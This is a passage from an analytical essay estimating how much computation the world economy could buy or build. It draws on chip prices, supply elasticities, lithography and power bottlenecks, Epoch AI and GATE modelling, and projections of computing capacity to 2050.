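Designers would find ways to use less memory. Nvidia is reportedly considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its planned Rubin Ultra chip, according to IT之家. Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same supply of DRAM could equip 50 percent more chips. Such substitution makes the supply of computation more elastic than the supply of its scarcest part, though each chip can do less.

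### Buying at cost

The most obvious way for a buyer with the power of a state to save money is to avoid paying Nvidia's profit. Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 cluster costs $8,665 per GPU to manufacture, including each GPU's share of the server and network. Servers sell for about $35,000 per GPU. Cottier and colleagues add 23 percent for networking, which brings the price to $43,000, about five times the manufacturing cost.

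Spread over five years of constant use, $8,665 comes to 20 cents an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the electricity at about 10 cents, so a state that bought at cost could run an H100 for perhaps 30 cents an hour, plus the cost of the building and its staff. That is about an eighth of the spring rent. At the chip's rated 8-bit speed, a dollar would buy 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the GWP bound would be 3 × 10^33 FLOP a year. This is higher than any figure calculated earlier from market prices, so a strict ceiling has to allow for it.

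The estimate is probably too favourable now. It leaves out the cost of designing the chips and partly uses component costs from 2023, before memory prices rose sharply. But the component prices include the profits of Nvidia's suppliers, and a state that controlled those firms as well could save more.

Still, buying memory at cost wouldn't create any more factories. Much of the recent rise in memory prices is presumably profit, which uses up no labour or materials, so a government could order memory makers to charge less. It would then pay less but get about the same amount of memory.

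This helps little, judging by a rough calculation from the supply curve. Even without a monopoly, suppliers with low costs earn a profit when the price rises to cover the costs of less efficient ones. If the elasticity of supply is a constant e, real costs make up e/(1+e) of total spending, or half when e is 1. If a state could pay every supplier only its own cost, the same money would buy 1.4 times as much computation at an elasticity of 1, and never more than 1.45 times as much at any elasticity. Removing the fivefold markup on an H100 cluster would be a further saving, but a buyer can make it only once.

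### Scale and experience

Larger production runs also lower the cost of each chip, because they spread the design cost over more chips. In May 2023 the lowest cloud price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could find for an H100 was $4.76 an hour. They thought that economies of scale and thinner margins might halve the price, but that it could not fall below about $1. By spring 2026 ordinary competition had already halved it, to $2.35.

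Learning by doing could lower costs further. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern in aircraft production in 1936. If each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction r, the cost after n doublings is (1 − r)^n times what it was. At 20 percent per doubling, three doublings would cut the cost roughly in half and ten would cut it by about 90 percent.

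A very large order would double cumulative chip production many times, so the price might eventually fall as workers and engineers learned from making the chips. But they can learn only from chips they have already made, so any savings would come late. Learning also does little to lower the price of land or fuel.

### One year or ten

Over one year, the rise in price would almost certainly outweigh the fall in costs from learning. With the elasticity of 0.3 from the 2017 memory boom, a 200-fold rise in spending would buy 3.4 times as many chips and raise the price 59-fold. Sellers are on course to ship about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would bring the cumulative total to about 53 million. A year of production at 3.4 times the 2026 rate would roughly triple that total. If costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, they would fall by about 30 percent.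 That reduction wouldn't offset the rise in price, even if buyers could get the chips at cost.

Over ten years, buyers and sellers have time to respond. Edgerton's booms lasted four to seven years, and the quantity of machinery responded far more than the quantity of memory does in a quarter or a year. Suppose the elasticity of supply is 5, so production rises 83-fold and the price 2.4-fold, and production stays at that level for a decade. The total number of chips ever made would double nine times. If each doubling cut the cost by 20 percent, learning would reduce it by a factor of 7.5, and computation would end up at about a third of today's price. If each doubling cut the cost by 10 percent, learning would almost cancel the price increase.

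So the bound is probably too high for a purchase within a year, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, and it could be too low for a programme that lasts a decade. The ten-year result is much less certain because it relies on extrapolating an elasticity measured on booms of 40 to 75 percent to an increase of 8,200 percent. It also assumes that the computer industry can keep drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which would be impossible if computation took 100 percent of output. The case for lower prices is stronger for a tenth of GWP. Part of the usual yearly fall in the price of computation also comes from this kind of learning, so a forecast that includes both would count some of it twice.

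### A bill for 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated a computing bill large enough for this to matter. They argued that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less is very unlikely by 2043, partly because the computation would be too expensive. They estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^30 FLOP over 30 years of learning. A second calculation, which adjusts a chip maker's estimate for training a brain-sized model, gave 8 × 10^34 FLOP, so they used a range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP for training.

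To price the training run, they assumed that an H100 achieves 10^15 FLOP/s in real use and would rent for $2.50 an hour at large scale. A dollar then buys 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, and the run would cost between $700 billion and $70 quadrillion. They added that they were "putting aside the sheer impossibility and market distortions of such gargantuan orders."

At the bottom of the range, the main obstacle in 2023 was the supply of chips, which that assumption leaves out. Buying 10^30 FLOP would have cost $700 billion, less than 1 percent of GWP, which sounds affordable. But AI Impacts estimated that the world's GPUs and TPUs could perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in early 2023, so the computation would have taken all of them about eight years. Nobody could have bought that much at $2.50 an hour in any reasonable time. Today the 40 million H100-equivalents in operation could do it in nine or ten months,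 at a cost a little below a year's rent for all of them.

The price matters most for runs in the middle of the range. At a constant $2.50 an hour, a run of 10^32 FLOP would cost about $70 trillion, or 55 percent of this year's GWP. But finishing it within a year would take about 80 times the world's present computing capacity, and that much demand would raise the price. Renting the present capacity for a year would cost $820 billion. Scaling up from there, the run would cost about twice GWP at an elasticity of 3 and about forty times GWP at an elasticity of 1. It would cost less than a year's GWP only if the elasticity were above about 6. Spread over ten years at an elasticity of 3, it would cost about $13 trillion a year, or a tenth of GWP, even if chips didn't improve.

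The world could not afford the top of the range, whatever happens to the price. The $70 quadrillion is about 550 times this year's GWP. Even at manufacturing cost and rated 8-bit speed, 10^35 FLOP would cost more than 30 years of world output. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected FLOP per dollar to improve 10- to 100-fold over about fifteen years, but the cost would still be 5 to 55 times this year's GWP.

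## How fast could production be expanded?

Nobody could buy six billion H100s within a year at any price, because the factories needed to make them would take longer than that to build. Extra money spent this year mostly changes who gets the chips that factories were already going to make. Several studies have therefore used physical limits instead of the world's budget, such as the number of chips that factories can produce or the electricity available to run them. For the rest of this decade, those limits are well below the GWP bound.

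### From lithography machines to power lines

Chip production depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost about $200 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In October ASML said it would be unable to meet all customer demand in 2027 or 2028 (Sterling and Vifflin, *ASML will be unable to meet AI-driven customer demand in 2027, 2028*, 2026). It plans to raise capacity by 30 percent in each of those years. ASML had aimed to make 110 EUV machines a year by 2028 and may now add about a dozen more (Khaleej Times, *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, 2026). The first phase of its expansion in Eindhoven isn't due until 2029, and some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

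These machines are scarce but not expensive by the standards of the world economy. All 110 would cost about $22 billion, less than 0.02 percent of GWP. ASML's latest quarter was a record $13 billion (Shilov 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*), or about 0.04 percent of GWP at an annual rate. A buyer who could spend all of GWP could outbid everyone else for the machines, but probably couldn't get many more of them before 2029.

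The machines go into chip factories, known as fabs. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for an economic model by Epoch AI, cites a study of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020 (VerWey, 2021). The projects took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. A leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*.

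Advanced memory also needs fabs and EUV machines, so its supply is slow to grow for the same reasons. Epoch AI noted in a 2024 study of the limits on AI training that much of that year's growth in high-bandwidth memory came from factories that had been making ordinary DRAM. Converting a factory is quicker than building a new one, but it leaves less ordinary DRAM for everyone else. Packaging capacity has grown faster. TSMC could package 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and the industry estimate for 2026 is about seven times that.

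Data centres can be built quickly. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, though Berg and Ho say that 16 months would normally be very impressive for such a project. Supplying power takes longer. In 2024 Epoch AI found that a gas or solar plant took less than two years to build, but a transformer could take two years to arrive, a connection to the American grid took about five years, and a new transmission line took about ten. Gas turbines have since become harder to get, with a wait of more than five years according to the Oak Ridge report covered by The Vanguard USA.

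Many of these steps can happen at the same time, so the slowest one determines the total delay. In 2026 the slowest seem to be lithography for chips, and turbines and grid connections for power. Judging by its price, memory is currently the scarcest part. The evidence for lithography and turbines is recent, but most of the other lead-time estimates are at least two years old and may be out of date.

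Money can shorten some of these waits. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that gas turbine makers together invest only about $5 billion a year. If cloud companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts (GW) of generation, the extra money would cover twenty years of that investment. They might well pay it, since generation is only about 7 percent of a data centre's cost. The essay concludes that people underestimate how much supply can grow when prices rise, but that a shortage of workers could be the worst bottleneck. This is a good argument about the next five years, but it has little bearing on the next year. ASML's customers are already making large down payments and facing higher prices, and they still can't get all the machines they want by 2028.

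### Four limits on a training run in 2030

Epoch AI asked whether the largest training run could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would take it to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It considered four possible limits. For power and chips, it projected the 2030 supply, estimated how much one developer could get, and calculated the largest run this would allow, assuming a run lasts two to nine months. For the other two limits, it estimated how much data would exist and how many training steps would fit into the time available.

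| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

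Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a larger training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts at peak, including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

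American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW at the time. If capacity grew 15 percent a year, it would reach about 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-equipped developer would have a third of that and could devote 80 percent of its share to one run. That comes to 8 GW, slightly more than the run would need.

Chip supply was a less restrictive limit. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow 30 to 100 percent a year, about as fast as packaging and high-bandwidth memory. In its median projection, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, five times as many as a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need.

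A larger model needs more data to make good use of the computation. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the indexed web has about 500 trillion. Training a model thirty times as large on thirty times as much text takes 900 times the computation, so the web's text would allow runs of up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images, audio and video might triple the supply of data, and text written by AI models could add more.

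The last limit is latency, the time signals take to travel. Training proceeds in steps, and each step has to finish before the next can start. A developer with more chips can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra data helps little. Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which a fibre-optic loop 11,000 kilometres long connects data centres across the United States. Communication would take 110 milliseconds per step, so about 240 million steps would fit in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per step, that would still allow a training run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

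Two years later, the forecast for chips looks too cautious. TSMC had planned to expand packaging by 60 percent a year through 2026, which would have brought it to about 87,000 wafers a month. The current estimate is 106,000. Epoch AI projected that all the world's AI chips could perform 2 × 10^30 to 4 × 10^31 FLOP a year by 2030. The 40 million H100-equivalents now in operation can perform about 2.5 × 10^30 at their rated speed, so the world has already reached the bottom of that range. Even the top of the range is less than half the working GWP bound of 10^32.

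A later forecast based on supply-chain bottlenecks has been more accurate so far. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. That rate implies about 44 million at the end of 2026, close to the estimated 40 million.

AI's power use has also grown faster than expected. If the world's AI chips needed half as much power as an H100 for the same performance, 40 million H100-equivalents would need 34 GW at peak. That is more than the 30 GW Epoch AI expected for AI in the United States in 2030, although the 34 GW covers the whole world and the efficiency is a guess. Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint, followed by packaging and memory. It thought wafer supply was unlikely to matter much, but ASML's shortage makes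 that doubtful.

The forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is still achievable. Even if no training run by the end of 2026 is larger than Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fourfold growth each year would bring the record to 1.3 × 10^29 by the end of 2030. Grok 4 used less than a hundredth of the compute allowed by the lowest estimate of the data limit, so no run has yet tested the limits for data or latency.

### A national project by the end of 2027

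Berg and Ho asked how much sooner a government could reach that point with their Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware. They assumed that 16-bit performance per dollar starts at the H100's 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s and improves 30 percent a year. Three years of spending then buys as much performance as about four years of spending at the first year's prices (1 + 1.3 + 1.69). Running all of this hardware for 100 days, with 8-bit arithmetic and at 40 percent of its rated speed, gives their figure of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

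Berg and Ho's second estimate extrapolates Nvidia's sales. The United States already had about $99 billion of AI hardware after depreciation, and they projected that it would add an average of $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 this would amount to 27 million H100-equivalents. They estimate that a 100-day run on these chips would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, although at 40 percent of rated speed it would be 1.9 × 10^29. Their overall figure is 2 × 10^29, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4.

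Berg and Ho then checked whether a single site could get enough power. They calculated that the chips would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. Power companies were already planning to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. They concluded that power would not be a worse bottleneck than chips.

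The 7.4 GW figure is probably too low. The listed assumptions produce it only if a chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed draws 40 percent of its full power, but a chip waiting for data or other chips still uses a lot of electricity. At full power, the same chips would need about 18 GW, twice the planned gas capacity. The project would then have to spread the run over several sites, which Epoch AI considered feasible in a 2024 study.

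The cost of the power plants would still be small. Berg and Ho estimated that 7.4 GW of capacity would cost $8 billion. At the recent American price of about $2,500 per kilowatt, 18 GW would cost $45 billion, or 6 percent of the three-year budget.

Enough chips will probably exist in time. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and the project would need about a quarter of them. Preparation time is a bigger problem. A 100-day run that finishes in 2027 has to start by late September, and Berg and Ho note that developers usually need time for smaller trial runs first. They leave out the effect of so much demand on prices. They also note that a war over Taiwan might prompt such a project but could cut off its supply of chips.

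### What haste costs in the GATE model

*GATE* assumes that a buyer can always expand production faster by paying more. The model simulates a world economy that divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research. A hypothetical planner chooses the division that makes people best off over the long run. More computation lets AI do more kinds of work, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

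For small purchases, the model uses a constant price. An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs 10^15 FLOP/s, so each dollar buys hardware that can do about 10^18 FLOP a year. About 30 percent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. For large purchases, the cost depends on x, the amount of computing capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. Rearranging the model's formula gives

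cost ÷ cost at the constant price = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

where a is a timescale and χ (the Greek letter chi) sets how steeply the cost rises. The default values are two years and 4. Adding a tenth to the stock then costs 1.3 times the constant price, doubling it costs 10 times, and tripling it costs 39 times. For very fast expansion, the formula behaves like a supply curve with an elasticity of 1/(χ − 1), or a third, which is close to the estimate from the 2017 memory boom.

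At $30,000 each, the entire GWP of $128 trillion would buy 4.3 billion H100s. With 40 million H100-equivalents already in place, the formula with GATE's defaults reduces this to about 88 million in the first year, at an average price of nearly $1.5 million each. Spending 24 percent of GWP would buy 56 million, almost two thirds as many.

The defaults appear too pessimistic, however. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the start of 2026. The formula implies that this year's AI capital spending of $1.02 trillion would add 8.5 million, but sellers are on course to ship about 33 million. The formula does not account for how early companies began to prepare, and much of this year's output comes from factories and orders planned well before the money arrived. If the formula is also four times too low for the largest purchase, all of GWP would buy about 350 million H100-equivalents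 in a year, which is still only a twelfth of what it would buy at a constant price.

Despite these costs, the planner in GATE invests far more than anyone does today. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of GWP. Workers worldwide are paid about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. Reaching that point a few years earlier is therefore worth a very large investment, even when most of the money goes to the extra cost of expanding quickly.

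Potlogea and Ho then made the model less optimistic. They assumed that developers would capture only part of the benefit of their research and that investors faced a 50 percent chance that AI would never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. Investment in the model fell to about 15 percent of GWP, still nearly twenty times the share that goes to AI capital spending this year. They suggest that fear of regulation or taxes might explain some of the gap between modeled and actual investment, but they don't claim to know the main cause.

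The high share is weak evidence of what the world ought to spend. The GATE model assumes that AI can replace workers at any task without robots or other equipment, and Epoch AI's announcement of it, *GATE* (2025), calls the model's immediate allocation of 20 percent of output to AI unrealistic. The default version also has the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, expresses similar disbelief. Still, the result is another reason to doubt the 1 percent cap. If investors became confident that AI would soon do most work, they would run out of machines to buy before they reached the limit of what they were willing to spend.

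### How fast an economy can copy itself

GATE's cost formula is largely a guess. A more direct approach is to calculate how quickly the world's factories could build more factories. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), did this in a 2026 series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

The calculation uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Binder combined tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out. If an economy consumes nothing and reinvests everything, its output has just three uses:

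output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital needed

The maximum growth rate is the highest rate at which every industry can grow together and still satisfy this equation. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. For example, suppose the only industry is a workshop that has $100 of equipment and makes $60 of new equipment a year, after paying for materials and repairs. If the workshop installs new equipment immediately, it grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months.

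Binder assumes that robots and AI can do all human work but that production methods otherwise stay the same. If new factories still needed human workers, the supply of workers would limit growth, because manufacturing can't increase it. The table adds the other obstacles one at a time.

| Obstacles included so far | Growth rate, plants used as today | Doubling time, years | Growth rate, plants running day and night | Doubling time, years |
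|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and their computers | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 3.0 | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Robots matter less than one might expect because they are cheap compared with the value of their work. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does $260,000 worth of work a year. Even if robots and the computers that run them cost ten times as much, the economy would double in about two years with plants used as much as they are today.

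These rates apply only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and the US economy is far from that mix. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Only about 13 percent of US GDP now goes to physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing. The rest is mostly consumer goods and services, which can't be used to build factories, so most of the output that the GWP bound counts couldn't become chips within a year.

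The second part of the series models the change in the mix of output, with living standards held at today's level. Machinery and metals could double within months because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries to expand, since they are already large and need a lot of capital. With plants running day and night, utilities would take 2.4 years to double, or about four years with realistic construction delays. The next doubling would take a little over two years, because by then the economy would have most of the industries it needs. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because most are in use and the largest surplus is in housing.

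In a later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that regulation and slow adoption would delay this growth but not stop it. The argument depends on full automation, which Binder says current AI is not close to achieving. If production still needed human workers, the expansion would presumably take longer.

One reader of the original posts pointed out that the four hours of battery storage Binder had assumed for solar power is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Another asked who would buy all this output if people's wants grow slowly. Other readers replied that rival states or companies might keep building for their own ends, as in an arms race.

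The most important objection for computation is that advanced chips might be the bottleneck. One reader argued that doubling chip production every year could be impossible at any price, because the industry is so complex and its lead times are so long. Binder answered that chips make up a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, so such an economy could make up for long lead times by starting more factories at once. Data centres account for only 0.5 percent of output in this economy. But Binder also admitted that he or she had not studied chips in detail, and that a larger industry in the tables could contain a hidden bottleneck.

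That answer may be enough if the goal is more of everything, but we can't treat chips as a small item if the goal is to make as many of them as possible. At its planned growth of 30 percent a year, ASML would double its capacity in 2.6 years, more than twice the doubling time of Binder's fully automated economy. Automation might speed ASML up, but it would still have to build the machines before any fab could use them.

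## Could the economy end up with more computation than the figure allows?

The GWP bound covers one year at that year's prices, and almost nothing would let the world exceed it within that year. Over a decade or more, the bound rises, mostly because computation gets cheaper. The world could then pass today's figure while spending only a few percent of its output on chips.

### Ways to spend more than a year's output

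The world's wealth is much larger than its annual output. It was about three times GWP when Grace checked Naik's estimate in 2016. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* finds that personal wealth rose 10.8 percent in 2025, faster than output. But much of that rise came from strong financial markets, and higher share prices don't in themselves produce more chips. If a family sold its house to buy chips, the buyer of the house would have that much less to spend on chips.

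The world could get slightly more computation by using up its stocks of metal, fuel and unsold goods. It could also stop repairing roads and factories, but this wouldn't raise the bound because GWP already includes the money spent on repairs. The 40 million chips already running add to the total, but they are less than one percent of the six billion the bound allows.

A country can spend more than it produces by borrowing from abroad. The United States could in principle buy chips worth more than its GDP if Taiwan and other exporters made them in return for a promise to pay later. But the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from. When a company borrows to buy chips, the lender gives up goods of the same value, and nobody can use a loan to get chips this year from a factory that opens in 2030.

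Businesses sell each other roughly as much as they sell to final buyers, but those sales don't add to the resources available for computers. GWP already counts the wafers, steel and chemicals they include in the prices of finished goods, so using a car's steel for computers means giving up the car.

An emergency can raise output itself. During the Second World War, American output grew by about three quarters between 1940 and 1944 after inflation, and by nearly a fifth in 1942 alone. The economy had a lot of spare capacity, with about one in seven workers unemployed in 1940. Many women also took paid jobs, which raised GDP because it excludes unpaid work at home. The world has fewer idle workers today, so a fifth is probably the most that an emergency could add in one year. The choice of chip and price changes the bound far more.

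### Chips bought over several years

Chips last for years, so a world that kept buying them would own more each year until old chips failed as fast as new ones arrived. If a share d of the stock drops out each year, the stock levels off at 1/d years of purchases. *GATE*'s rate of 30 percent gives 3.3 years of purchases. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) assumes that all chips last five years and that a third of those left fail each year after that, which gives about seven.

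If the world spent all of its output on 5.1 billion bare H100s every year, it would end up with 17 billion on GATE's assumption or 36 billion on Shiller's. At rated 8-bit speed, those chips would perform 1.1 or 2.2 × 10^33 FLOP a year, respectively. Both figures are close to the highest bounds calculated from purchase prices, so accumulating chips wouldn't take the world far beyond those bounds.

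### The bound in 2050

The bound rises over time because FLOP per dollar and GWP both grow. Cotra's Bio Anchors model starts from 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025 and assumes that this doubles every 2.5 years. GWP was about $118 trillion in 2025, so the bound using these values was 4.7 × 10^31 FLOP a year.

The amount of computation a dollar buys would double ten times in the 25 years to 2050, making it 1,024 times as large. If GWP grows 3 percent a year, it will be 2.1 times as large by then, or about $250 trillion. The bound would therefore rise about 2,100-fold, to 10^35 FLOP a year or 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s. Almost all of the increase comes from the falling price of computation, since the bound would still rise about a thousandfold if the economy didn't grow at all.

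Cotra called the price forecast the least robust part of the model and said it was even less reliable after 2040. In 2022 she raised the starting value to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, and Hadshar lists the reasons. The newer A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used, big companies paid only a third to a half of the public rental price, and programs had begun to reach half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. The estimated cost of Grok 4 implies about 10^18 FLOP per dollar in 2025. By that measure, Cotra's first value was 2.5 times too low and her revised value was nearly four times too high.

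The price of computation has recently fallen faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* divides the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It measures performance as each chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in its arithmetic, so a switch to lower precision doesn't count as progress. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Cotra's rate works out to 32 percent a year, just below that interval.

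Three years is a short period from which to predict 2050, and the gains were uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the average is the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also 49 percent a year over nine years. In data collected by AI Impacts, instructions per dollar grew even faster between 1940 and 2014, about tenfold every five years. However, AI Impacts later found that the cheapest computing was improving only tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

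The table shows what each assumption implies for 2050, with GWP at $250 trillion.

| Assumption | Starting FLOP per dollar | Gain per year | FLOP per dollar in 2050 | Bound in 2050, FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 18% | 5.7 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^34 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | 32% | 4.1 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^35 |
| Measured trend, low end | 10^18 in 2026 | 36% | 1.6 × 10^21 | 4.0 × 10^35 |
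| Cotra, 2022 starting value | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 32% | 3.9 × 10^21 | 9.6 × 10^35 |
| Measured trend | 10^18 in 2026 | 49% | 1.4 × 10^22 | 3.5 × 10^36 |
| Measured trend, high end | 10^18 in 2026 | 66% | 1.9 × 10^23 | 4.7 × 10^37 |

The superforecasters' slow rate deserves the least weight because, according to Hadshar, some of them used old data and predicted future prices higher than those already available. Even so, their bound for 2050 is more than a hundred times today's working figure of 10^32.

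A rising bound also leaves more room for actual computing to grow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. This reflects about a 1.5-fold improvement in performance per dollar multiplied by a 1.7-fold increase in spending. At that growth rate, existing hardware would reach the bound in five and a half years if prices and GWP stayed fixed, or in about ten if performance per dollar kept improving at 49 percent a year and GWP grew 3 percent. By then the world would be spending everything it produces on chips, so growth has to slow well before that.

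### Five paths for the world's chips

Shiller needed a projection of computing capacity to estimate how many AI systems might have traits, such as stable goals and a personality, that would make them candidates for moral consideration. The projection starts from Nvidia's sales of Blackwell chips and assumes the world added 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 2025. Five scenarios vary how much performance per dollar improves and how much production, measured by spending, grows.

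| Scenario | Total gain in performance per dollar | Growth in production | FLOP/s in 2030 | FLOP/s in 2035 | FLOP/s in 2040 | FLOP/s in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | none | none | 7.8 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Rather conservative | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^23 | 8.3 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Moderate | 16-fold | 10-fold | 6.2 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
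| Rather optimistic | 64-fold | 25-fold | 7.1 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| Highly optimistic | 512-fold | 50-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

The moderate scenario and both optimistic ones pass today's working bound of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s between 2030 and 2035, while the two conservative ones never reach it. Shiller's figures are peak speeds, so a fairer comparison is with today's bound at rated 8-bit speed, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. The optimistic scenarios pass that by 2035 and the moderate one by 2040. Multiplying out the moderate scenario's assumptions gives only about half of Shiller's figure for 2050, but that is still above both versions of the bound.

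None of these scenarios requires spending an extreme share of output on chips. Yearly chip spending reaches about $1 trillion in the moderate scenario and $5 trillion, or 4 percent of this year's GWP, in the highly optimistic one. The world passes today's bound because each dollar buys more computation, which will also have raised the bound by 2035 or 2050. At the highly optimistic scenario's assumed prices, a GWP of $250 trillion could buy about 50 times as many chips as that scenario includes.

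The lower scenarios already look too low. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s at rated 8-bit speed. That is more than twice Shiller's starting figure, though Shiller notes that this figure leaves out chips from earlier years. The roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now running provide about 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so the world seems to have reached the highly conservative scenario's figure for 2030 four years early.

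### If AI makes the economy grow faster

Shiller's scenarios leave out the possibility that AI speeds up chip production. AI could also raise GWP, which would pay for more chips to run more AI.

The strength of this feedback depends on how much extra computation adds to output. Suppose the world spends a fixed share of GWP on computation, the price of computation stays the same, and one percent more computation raises output by ε percent. If output rises by one percent for some other reason, the world buys one percent more computation. That adds ε percent to output, which pays for more computation that adds another ε² percent, and so on. The total increase in output is 1/(1 − ε) percent. With ε at 0.02, the feedback adds almost nothing, but as ε approaches 1, the total grows without limit, and only the time it takes to build things restrains growth.

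Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, explain how the effect could get that large. In a standard model of the economy, doubling both workers and machines doubles output, but spending output can't add more people. If AI could do everything workers do, the economy could spend its output on AI workers as well as machines, and population would no longer limit growth. New research could speed up growth further, because every factory can use the same idea at once.

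They define explosive growth as GWP rising to at least 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. They calculate that if the economy saves a share s of its output, AI workers can produce such growth only if each costs at most $150,000 × s^(10/7). They assume that matching a human brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s and that a dollar of hardware performs 2 × 10^18 FLOP a year. An AI worker then costs about $15,000, so saving 20 percent of output is enough, and many countries save that much. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation, however, the economy would have to save all of its output.

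The calculation has the same weakness as the GWP bound, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge, because it assumes that demand doesn't raise the price of computation, even though the quantities involved are very large. If each AI worker needs 10^15 FLOP/s, today's AI chips could run about 80 million of them at full speed. Running one for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers would take 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly all of today's working bound.

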